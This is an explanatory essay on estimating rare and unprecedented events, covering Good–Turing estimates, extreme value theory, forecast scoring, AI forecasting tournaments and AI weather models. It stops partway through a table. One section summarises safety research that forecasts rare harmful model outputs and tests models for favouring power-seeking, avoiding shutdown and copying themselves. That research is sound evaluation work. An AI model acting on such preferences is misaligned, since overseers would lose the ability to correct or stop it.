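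Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Part of each key was a three-letter sequence, which an operator picked from a book that listed all such sequences in random order. Operators tended to open the book at the same places, for example where the binding was creased, so some entries came up repeatedly. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that operators had used the current, unknown entry before. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis with his permission. *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) applied it to moths, words and chess.

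| Sample | Observations | Kinds | Kinds that appear once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moths in a light trap | 15,609 | 240 | 35 | 0.2% |
| Words in American newspapers | 43,989 | 6,001 | 2,976 | 7% |
| Nouns in an essay by Macaulay | 8,045 | 2,048 | 990 | 12% |
| Openings in published chess games | 385 | 174 | 126 | 33% |

A foreigner who learned all 6,001 newspaper words would still find about one word in fifteen unfamiliar. The estimate gives the combined probability of the unseen words but not their number, which is harder to estimate. Efron and Thisted (1976) tried to do so for Shakespeare, whose works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of which appear only once. They calculated that he knew at least 35,000 more, and noted that no upper bound is possible.

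*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) showed that the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/N and 0.618/N for large samples, where N is the number of observations. For 1,000 observations, that is a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. A population of some 1,170 equally common species comes close to this worst case. The naturalist's catch is very different from such a population. If 15 species appear in it exactly twice, the same paper's formula gives a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points.

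For very rare things, an error that is small in percentage points can be large in proportion to the true chance. Suppose all the species are common except one, which makes up one moth in 10,000. A catch of 1,000 misses it 90% of the time. No species then appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, but the true chance of a new species is 0.01%. About 9% of the time, the catch includes exactly one such moth, and the estimate is 0.1%, although no new species is left to find. The two errors cancel on average, but the estimate is wrong in more than 99% of catches. More generally, according to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator of the missing mass can become proportionally accurate for every possible population without further assumptions.

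Engineers have long used Good–Turing estimates to reserve some probability in language models for words absent from the training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applied the estimate to the false statements that language models produce even when the models' probabilities match how often things are true.

### Extending the tail

Good–Turing sorts observations into kinds with no order among them, so it cannot estimate the chance of a flood twice as high as the record. Counting past occurrences doesn't help either. CliMA (2022), a climate-modelling project at the California Institute of Technology, notes that if an event has occurred k times, the relative uncertainty in its estimated frequency is about 1/√k. That is 10% for an event seen 100 times and 50% for one seen four times. The method fails for an event that has never occurred.

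Extreme value theory gets around this by assuming a shape for the tail, the part of a distribution that covers the largest values. Take the wettest day of each year. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many observations approaches one family of curves, whatever the distribution of ordinary days looks like. The family is called the generalized extreme value distribution:

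P(maximum ≤ x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

A statistician estimates the three parameters from the recorded maxima and then uses the curve to calculate the probability of larger values. The location μ and the scale σ set where the maxima lie and how widely they spread. The shape ξ determines how the probability falls far beyond the record. If ξ is negative, there is a highest possible value. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes its limiting case, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail shrinks exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail shrinks more slowly, and enormous values remain possible.

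The following figures are for a made-up town with μ = 100 mm and σ = 20 mm. Each figure is a daily rainfall, and the year's wettest day has the stated chance of exceeding it.

| Shape ξ | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 107 mm | 136 mm | 160 mm | 175 mm |
| 0 | 107 mm | 145 mm | 192 mm | 238 mm |
| 0.2 | 108 mm | 157 mm | 251 mm | 398 mm |

These curves would be hard to tell apart with thirty years of records. But an engineer designing a drain to survive the thousand-year storm would have to plan for more than twice as much rain under the last curve as under the first.

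The theory also assumes that the same process produces both the recorded maxima and the larger ones. A curve fitted to the heights of tsunamis caused by earthquakes would be little help in estimating the waves from the collapse of a Hawaiian volcano's flank, which form differently.

### Learning about large outbursts from small ones

Some populations of plants and animals boom at irregular intervals, and the largest booms are often missing from the record. In *Forecasting unprecedented ecological fluctuations*, Bray and Wang (2020) looked for a law connecting small booms with large ones. They used about eight years of data on Baltic plankton in a closed laboratory tank, 20 years on barnacles, algae and mussels on a New Zealand shore, and decades of carbon dioxide measurements from Harvard Forest.

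Each period above a baseline counted as one outburst, and its size was the area between the curve and the baseline. In all three ecosystems, average size grew roughly as duration to the power 1.5, so an outburst that lasted four times as long was, on average, about eight times as large. The average shape of an outburst was also similar across the three ecosystems.

Their method estimates only one number from the available data, the average size of an outburst of unit duration. It then stretches the standard shape to make artificial outbursts larger than any in the data. An existing forecasting program predicts the next value by finding similar moments in the past. It searches the artificial outbursts as well as the real record, because the real record would contain nothing similar when a population reached a new high.

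To test this, Bray and Wang cut the records into short segments, each a month long for the plankton. They trained the program on the half with the lowest average values and had it predict the largest 5% of values in the remaining segments. Each plankton forecast was for the next measurement, about half a week ahead. Adding the artificial outbursts significantly reduced the errors across the species in all three ecosystems.

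The outbursts were unexpected given only the calm segments, but the researchers had already seen them when checking the power law against the complete records. Each forecast also started from the latest measurements, which could include an outburst already under way. The large outbursts, which Bray and Wang call "Black Swan" events, are better described as gray swans, because ecologists know that populations boom. Their method ignores the limits that food and space set on a population, so it could go wrong if it extrapolates far enough.

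### Rare behaviour in language models

A company may test a language model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. A failure that happens once in a million queries would probably not show up in the test but would happen many times a day after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, used extreme value theory to forecast such failures.

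Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each query would produce the bad behaviour, whereas a normal test records only whether it did. They measured this because a model that refuses a request 999 times may comply the next time. They then examined how the probability rises among the riskiest queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 10⁻³ chance. Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from −4 to −3. The method assumes that each further factor of ten shrinks it by a quarter again. The exponent is then −2.25 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and −1.69 for the riskiest in 100,000, which is a probability of 2%. In practice, the researchers fitted this trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test. The trend rests on the assumption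 that the probabilities, after a logarithmic transformation, have a Gumbel tail.

The chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour is the same calculation as for the 200 disasters, except that each query has its own probability:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance, the total is 63%, even though no single query is dangerous.

The main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A forecast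 that is too low could lead a company to release an unsafe model. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten.

Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

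The researchers also generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They were most interested in cases where no prompt in the sample had made the model favour the bad option. In those cases, the forecasts of the highest probability of the bad option were off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18.

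### Maps of storms that have not happened

In August 2026, MIT News described a program that generates plausible disaster scenarios worse than any in its training data. *Generating scenarios for extreme events, without extreme data* (Chu, 2026) gives the example of a city whose record rainfall is 200 millimetres and whose planners want to know what a 300-millimetre storm would look like. The method comes from *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (Chang and Sapsis, 2025), which appeared in *Nature Communications* on 20 August 2026.

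Chang and Sapsis trained a neural network to turn coarse rainfall maps of the United States into detailed ones. A network trained only to match example maps tends to miss extremes that the examples don't include. They therefore added a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

error on the example maps + λ × W

W is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions of peak rainfall, one from the network's maps and one that the researchers supply. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The weight λ sets how much W counts.

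The example maps covered only half a year, but the distribution of daily peaks came from the 25 years from 1999 to 2023. When the network then processed coarse maps from all 25 years, its peaks closely followed the true distribution, while those of an ordinary network were far too low. But the average error of the maps rose by 8%. The network put some storms in the wrong place, and on one of the days illustrated in the paper, it produced an extreme storm when there had been none.

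The news article's title is therefore only partly right. The network had few or no maps of the most extreme storms, but it had statistics on how often extreme rainfall occurred, taken from a record that included those storms. Sapsis told MIT News that it matters to be able "to put a probability on an event that hasn't happened yet". With this method, however, the user supplies the probability and gets a picture of what the event might look like.

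Chang and Sapsis also tried a made-up distribution with a heavier tail than the real record, and the network produced heavier storms to match. They present these storms as scenarios that depend on the assumed distribution, not as evidence that such storms will occur. In a simpler problem with one hidden peak, they trained 20 networks from different random starting points, and all of them produced high values, but in widely different places. A more direct check is to compare generated extremes with real ones the researchers held back, as *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) does for severe storms.

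### When the future comes from a different source

All these methods assume that the future resembles the sample in some important way. Good's 7% estimate was based on newspaper word statistics published in 1911, so it applied to newspapers of that period. Today's newspapers contain words for things that did not exist then, and the 1911 sample could not have shown how quickly the language would change. Similarly, a warming climate can change the tail of a rainfall distribution while engineers are still using the old one. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the kind of query changes, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

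Such a change is sometimes noticeable afterwards. If the naturalist's next 100 moths include 15 new species instead of about three, the population has probably changed or the trap has moved. But this evidence comes too late to help predict the first of the new species.

Forecasters also can't use these methods to identify a new kind of event. They can't tell from the 3% estimate whether the next new moth will be harmless or a crop pest. Extreme value theory can describe a larger flood, but only because someone has already chosen to measure floods. Jones and colleagues had to specify each behaviour before they could forecast it, and a network that generates rainfall maps can't forecast an earthquake.

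### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Bayes' rule redistributes probability only among explanations already on the list, so it doesn't determine how an observer should adjust when a new one comes to mind. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. For example, an observer might think a coin is two-headed with probability 0.9 and fair with probability 0.1 until a friend suggests there may be a magnet under the table. If the observer gives the magnet a probability of 0.2, the other two fall to 0.72 and 0.08, which keeps their ratio at nine to one.

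The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson object to reverse Bayesianism because a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You suspect an affair and think it much less likely that the two are merely good friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. The secret visit is now weaker evidence of an affair, so it seems reasonable to think an affair less likely relative to friendship than you did before. Reverse Bayesianism does not allow this change.

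An observer can also expect to discover possibilities that it cannot yet describe. In later work, Karni and Vierø let a decision-maker assign a probability to such discoveries, but their theory does not specify how large it should be. For moths or words, the observer could use the Good–Turing estimate, which relies on counting the kinds that have appeared only once. For a new type of weapon or financial crisis, there may be no long series of comparable observations from which to make that count.

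## Forecasting wars, crises and other rare world events

When there is no long record of past cases to count, forecasters have to rely on judgement. They estimate the probability of a specific event, such as an invasion or a bank collapse, then wait to see whether it happens. One forecast is weak evidence of skill, so graders score many together, and which forecasts they include can determine who ranks highest.

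### Grading a probability

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability p happen in about a fraction p of cases. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a financial crisis, which should occur in about 10% of the years for which the forecaster gave it a 10% chance. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If wars break out in 2% of countries each year, someone who says 2% for every country is calibrated but doesn't show where war is more likely. A better forecaster gives some countries much higher probabilities than others and is still calibrated.

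A scoring rule combines both qualities in one number. A common one is the Brier score:

Brier score = (q − y)²

Here q is the probability the forecaster stated, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q. The expected score is

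p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only if q equals p. Any exaggeration or understatement therefore makes the expected score worse.

The logarithmic score, which is the surprisal of whatever happened, is also proper, but it treats rare events very differently. If an event happens after a forecast of 2%, the Brier score is 0.960 and the surprisal is 5.6 bits. After a forecast of 0.1%, they are 0.998 and 10 bits, and after a forecast of zero, they are 1 and infinity. So the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecaster who thought a catastrophe unlikely from one who thought it impossible. Suppose 100 independent events each have a true probability of 2%. There is a 13% chance that none happens, in which case a forecaster who said 0% every time gets a better Brier score than one who correctly said 2%. There is a 27% chance that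 exactly one happens, in which case they tie.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 events a 2% chance, and 20 of them happen, which matches the forecast. A rival gives each event a 60% chance. The public is interested only in the 20 events that happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score on the 20 events that happened | Brier score on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 2% | 0.96 | 0.020 |
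| Always says 60% | 0.16 | 0.356 |

The rival made the same forecast for the 20 events that happened and the 980 that didn't, so it seems to have foreseen the disasters only if graders look at the 20 alone. When graders look only at events that happened, the score is (1 − q)², where q is the forecast probability. Saying 100% every time then gets the best score, zero, whatever the forecaster believes.

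The problem takes its name from *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015). After a catastrophe, forecasters who exaggerated the risk can look wiser than those who reported it honestly. The paper lists newspaper headlines that celebrated the few economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

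The same reversal affects forecasts of quantities, such as rainfall or economic growth. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each was the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster could know beforehand and a random part that nobody could. The random part accounted for two-thirds of the variance. They compared three forecasters:

- The perfect forecaster states the knowable part.
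- The unconditional forecaster always states the long-run average, zero.
- The extremist takes the perfect forecast and adds 2.5.

| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean absolute error, largest 5% | Mean squared error, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.04 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 6.96 | 1.16 | 1.61 |

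The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall and the best on the largest outcomes.

This happens because extreme outcomes in this simulation are mostly due to luck. On average, only a third of an outcome's distance from zero could be known in advance. The largest 5% of outcomes average about 2.1, so the perfect forecasts for them average about 0.7, which is 1.4 too low. The extremist's forecasts for the same cases average 3.2, which is only 1.1 too high. The perfect forecaster made no mistake, because by choosing the largest outcomes, the grader selected cases in which luck had pushed the result above any sensible forecast.

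Tichy shows the same effect with supermarket sales. Sales can't be negative, so for items that sold nothing on a particular day, every forecast was either zero or too high, and even an ideal forecaster seems too optimistic. The bias disappears if the grader groups items by forecast instead of by outcome, for example by checking whether items forecast to sell about ten sold ten on average.

The dilemma is worst for events that are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the random part of the outcome small, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extremes. Grading only the days when an event happened can penalize a good forecaster of wars, but not an astronomer who forecasts eclipses.

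### Fairer ways to grade extremes

Keeping all the cases but giving extreme outcomes more weight creates the same incentive. If a grader multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters get the best expected score by multiplying their own probability for each outcome by that outcome's weight, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

The weight has to go on the questions instead. A forecaster who gives a full probability distribution for the number of deaths in a war has answered every question of the form "will the number exceed z?" Adding up the Brier scores for every value of z gives the continuous ranked probability score, which is proper. Adding them up only for high values of z gives a threshold-weighted version, which is also proper because every case still counts, including those in which hardly anybody died. In the simulation, with the threshold at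 the top 5%, this version restored the correct ranking of the forecasters: 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. In further simulations, however, statistical tests that used weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the better forecaster than tests that used unweighted ones.

Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy for forecasts that consist of a single number. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, found one by splitting the squared error into a part for low values and a part for high values. Suppose the dividing line is 20 mm of rain. A forecast of 10 mm when 30 mm falls and a forecast of 30 mm when 10 mm falls both have a squared error of 400. The heavy-rain part is 100 for the first forecast and 300 for the second, so false alarms worsen a forecaster's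 heavy-rain score.

Graders can also choose the cases before anyone knows the outcomes. For instance, they could score every question that a prediction market priced below 5%. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is roughly the traders' estimate of its probability. The market then serves as the reference observer. Forecasters get credit for spotting the few surprises and for not raising alarms about the rest.

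Competitors must not control which cases are used to compare them. Taggart imagines a weather agency that compares two systems, A and B, only when at least one forecasts 20 mm of rain or more. B's developers can then bring a case into the comparison by forecasting exactly 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat A's forecast. If the agency instead selects cases by A's forecasts alone, A's developers can avoid comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

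### Language models in forecasting tournaments

By late 2026, systems built on language models were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on typical tournament questions. Many of the humans in these comparisons are superforecasters, people with outstanding records in the tournaments that psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues began running in 2011.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, one of the main tests. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program generates the other half from data series such as share prices and records of armed conflict. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

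AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than that. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

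The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objected that this measures the models against human performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the institute lists the same weakness as a caveat and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

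The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving humans and AI systems the same questions in the same season and hiding the humans' answers from the AI systems. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots, which are programs that use language models to research and answer the questions. A score below zero means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
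|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pro team's. A score of −20 means that the bot team gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pro team did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gave the latest figure and found no statistically significant difference between the teams. Individual Pros still had an advantage over individual bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring, when Metaculus used 99 shared questions.

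The bots have also done well against the much larger field in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots were first, fourth and fifth in the summer competition on 20 August. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best humans.

### Whether this skill extends to surprises

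Most tournament questions are not about surprises. Typical examples from the spring tournament were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before mid-March. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus reminds them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sensible for most questions, but a bot that follows it will rarely give a high probability to an upheaval.

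In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, meaning traders considered the answers almost certain. Forecasters were generally shown a market price from ten days before their forecasts were due, so Dominus asked how well they would have done by copying it.

On ForecastBench's scale, higher is better and answering 50% every time scores 50. Copying the market price would score 70.9. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Each lead over the price is statistically significant when tested alone, but neither is after correcting for the number of entries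 tested.

Relative to the market, the average entry did best on questions priced near 50% and did 0.035 Brier points worse on nearly settled ones. Among the 90 strongest entries, the gap was only 0.013. This comparison is the closest these results come to scoring unlikely events separately, and it gives no sign that language models spot surprises that traders miss. If a price of 2% is about right, forecasters who depart from it will score worse on average, and many entries evidently departed from such prices too often or too far.

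A more direct test would need many questions. Suppose a round includes 100 questions that the market prices at 2%, and those prices are right on average. About two of the events will happen, and a forecaster's rank may depend on the probabilities it gave those two.

Testing models on past events would give researchers many more wars and crises to use, but a model's training data may already include the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, warns against relying on such tests. It cites a study in which models told to pretend they did not know the outcomes had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that did not know them. Search tools can also return articles published after the event. In one test on 177 old questions, a language model scored 0.0934 and a human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better), but other researchers did not find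 the same result on a different set of questions.

Some bot builders allow for surprises without trying to identify them. They set a minimum and a maximum probability, so that the bot never forecasts 0.1%, for example. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 38% of the prize winners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament did this, and they tended to score higher than the other winners. Such limits can help because the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who says 0.1% instead of 1% gains 0.013 bits each time the event doesn't happen and loses 3.3 bits if it does, so one surprise cancels the gains from about 254 correct forecasts. The limits also reduce the losses from mundane failures, such as a bot misreading the question or relying on old news.

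Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so in September. People remember this example because it happened, so by itself it has the same flaw as grading only the 20 disasters. A run of errors in the same direction is stronger evidence of bias, but a fair test would also include the unlikely AI advances that did not happen. Errors about AI progress may also share a single cause, in which case ten of them are much weaker evidence of bias than ten independent errors.

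Alexander also describes a way of studying events that happen only once. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are having AI systems forecast games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how often each outcome follows, which is impossible with a real war. The institute wants to test conditional forecasts ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). AI systems from about a year earlier did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions.

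### Revising a forecast when news arrives

Few wars arrive without any warning, so a forecaster who starts with a low probability can still do well by responding correctly to the signs. Suppose a country has a 1% chance of being invaded this year, and that its neighbour would mass troops on the border in 80% of the cases that lead to invasion and 4% of those that don't. If troops appear, Bayes' rule gives

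(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.04) = 17%

A military build-up is strong evidence for an invasion, so a forecaster should raise the probability above 1%, but 80% is too high because invasions are rare and most build-ups end without one.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested whether models revise their forecasts by the right amount. They asked each model a question from Metaculus, then asked it again with a later news item, and compared the change in its probability with the change in the human crowd's forecast. They did not grade the revisions against the final outcomes, because that would reward a model for jumping to 100% on weak evidence that happened to favor the correct outcome.

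Across 1,613 pairs of questions and news items, the models changed their forecasts much less than the crowd did. Yuan and colleagues say in their summary that the models often moved in the right direction, but in their detailed results they report low agreement with the crowd's direction. Versions trained to reason step by step did better than the others. All the models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much larger models that now lead forecasting tournaments. The comparison also treats the crowd's revision as the right one, although the crowd may have been reacting to more than the single article the researchers matched to each change.

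Stronger systems benefit from news. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the Brier score of one leading system, the AIA Forecaster, became 3.6 times worse on live questions when researchers removed its search tool. But a system that benefits greatly from news could still revise its forecast too little, or too much, when a war becomes more likely.

### War in countries that have long been at peace

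Researchers who forecast armed conflict define unexpected wars differently, as those that break out in countries without recent violence. The best single predictor of war is recent war, because fighting often resumes where it has just stopped. A model that uses only each country's history of violence can therefore seem impressive while failing to anticipate any war in a peaceful country.

For example, suppose 40 countries have had a recent conflict and 160 have long been at peace. Over the next year, violence breaks out in 12 of the 40 and 2 of the 160. A simple model rates all of the 40 as high-risk and all of the 160 as low-risk. Researchers often grade such models by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen country where violence broke out than to a randomly chosen country where it did not, with ties counting as half.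 A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Countries graded | Outbreaks | AUC of the history-only model |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 14 | 0.85 |
| 160 long at peace | 2 | 0.50 |

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call the second row the hard problem. Their test uses a country's history as the reference observer, so a war is unexpected if the country's record of violence gave no reason to expect it. The test also avoids the forecaster's dilemma because they select countries by their past and grade the forecasts for all of them, including the many that stay at peace.

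Mueller and Rauh looked for warning signs of conflict in more than four million newspaper articles. One program identified a small number of topics in the articles and measured how much of each country's coverage was about each one. A second program learned which mixtures of topics tended to come before an outbreak of conflict. The news improved forecasts most for countries without recent violence, where past conflict is little help in predicting new outbreaks. Tensions that have not yet led to deaths can still change news coverage.

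Even a good model will raise many false alarms. If it flags 20 of the 160 countries above and catches both outbreaks, 18 of its 20 warnings are false. Whether the warnings are still useful depends on what prevention costs and how well it works. Mueller and Rauh built a simple economic model of whether to act on such warnings and concluded that acting early could save far more than it costs, because wars are so destructive.

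Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo use the Violence Early-Warning System, or ViEWS, to forecast monthly deaths from armed conflict up to three years ahead, for whole countries and for map squares about 55 kilometres wide. Most squares have no deaths in most months, so predicting that next month will be like this one is usually right but cannot anticipate an outbreak. For a forecasting competition that began in 2020, the ViEWS team therefore asked entrants to predict the change in deaths instead of the number. In a later competition, for 2023 and 2024, it asked for a probability distribution over the number of deaths and graded entries with the continuous ranked probability score. Entrants could then earn credit for giving a small probability to a very bloody month in a quiet country, even if their main prediction was a quiet month.

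### Yes-or-no accuracy and the size of the loss

Taleb, who popularised the term "black swan", argues that skill at yes-or-no questions is a poor guide to surviving extreme events. He and Tetlock set out the distinction in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). Someone who bets on whether a war will happen can lose only the stake, however large the war is, but someone who lives or invests in the region can lose far more in a large war than in a small one.

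Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 5% chance that a conflict will kill more than 1,000 people. Among conflicts that pass this threshold, let the chance that the toll exceeds x be

(1,000 / x)^α

If α is 3, these conflicts kill 1,500 people on average. If α is 1.1, they kill 11,000. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite in theory. The yes-or-no forecast is 5% in every case and gets the same Brier score. As with the rainfall curves for the made-up town, a short record would hardly show which curve applies, because the median death tolls are close, at about 1,260 if α is 3 and 1,880 if it is 1.1.

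Taleb concludes that people should put their effort into limiting the harm an extreme event can do to them rather than into forecasting it. For example, they can keep reserves and avoid debts that could ruin them.

Tetlock accepts the distinction but not the conclusion. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner argue that nobody can prepare for everything, so people who decide what to prepare for are already estimating probabilities and might as well do it carefully. They also point out that much of the harm from a shock comes later and is easier to forecast. Perhaps nobody could have usefully estimated the probability of the attacks of 11 September 2001, but afterwards forecasters could sensibly estimate how likely the United States was to invade Afghanistan. Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers later replied to Taleb in *False Dichotomy Alert*, arguing that improving probability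 estimates is compatible with raising awareness of extreme risks.

The disagreement is partly about how specific a forecast must be to guide preparations. An engineer can strengthen every building in a city without predicting an earthquake, but deciding which cities to strengthen requires at least a rough ranking of risks. Tournament results support Tetlock's view that forecasters can produce such a ranking. They don't address Taleb's point about severity, because the answer to a yes-or-no question shows whether an event crossed a threshold but not by how much.

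Some evidence suggests that this blind spot matters for language models. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for distributions of quantities whose accelerating growth may suddenly change course, as in epidemics and financial booms. More capable models gave worse distributions. They extrapolated the growth aggressively and set the upper end of the range too high, while the lower end stayed where it was. When the researchers graded the same answers at a single conventional threshold, the more capable models scored better.

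These models overestimated extremes, whereas Taleb mostly worries about people who underestimate them. Yes-or-no grading can hide either error. In the spring tournament, by contrast, the bots did better than the Pros on questions that asked for a number, although Metaculus cautions that there were only 21 of these. Merrill and colleagues recommend adding scores that have no upper limit and cover the whole range of outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about quantiles, such as the value that a quantity has only a 5% chance of exceeding, to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

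## Weather models and storms stronger than any in their training data

Weather researchers can grade forecasts on the size of an extreme event as well as on whether it happened, because they have worldwide records of temperature, wind, rain and pressure every few hours. They can also delete every strong storm from a forecasting program's training data, retrain it, and test how well it forecasts one. The training data are then the reference observer, and the task is to forecast the event, usually one to ten days ahead.

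A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each part will change. The equations apply to a hurricane whether or not anyone has seen one as strong. Most AI weather models contain no such equations. Engineers train them on pairs of snapshots of the global atmosphere, typically six hours apart, adjusting each model until it can closely predict the later snapshot from the earlier one. A five-day forecast takes 20 such steps, each starting from the output of the last. The snapshots usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics-based model. The best AI models are now more accurate on average than the best physics-based ones, and run tens of thousands of times faster.

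### Deleting the strongest cyclones

Tropical cyclones, also called hurricanes or typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could forecast the strongest cyclones when its training data included only weaker ones. The study used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model from the chip company NVIDIA, because training it from scratch takes relatively little computing power.

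The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. ERA5 underestimates the strength of cyclones, so the researchers adjusted their thresholds to account for this. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above, and they counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They trained FourCastNet on five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015.

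| Version | Snapshots left out of training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
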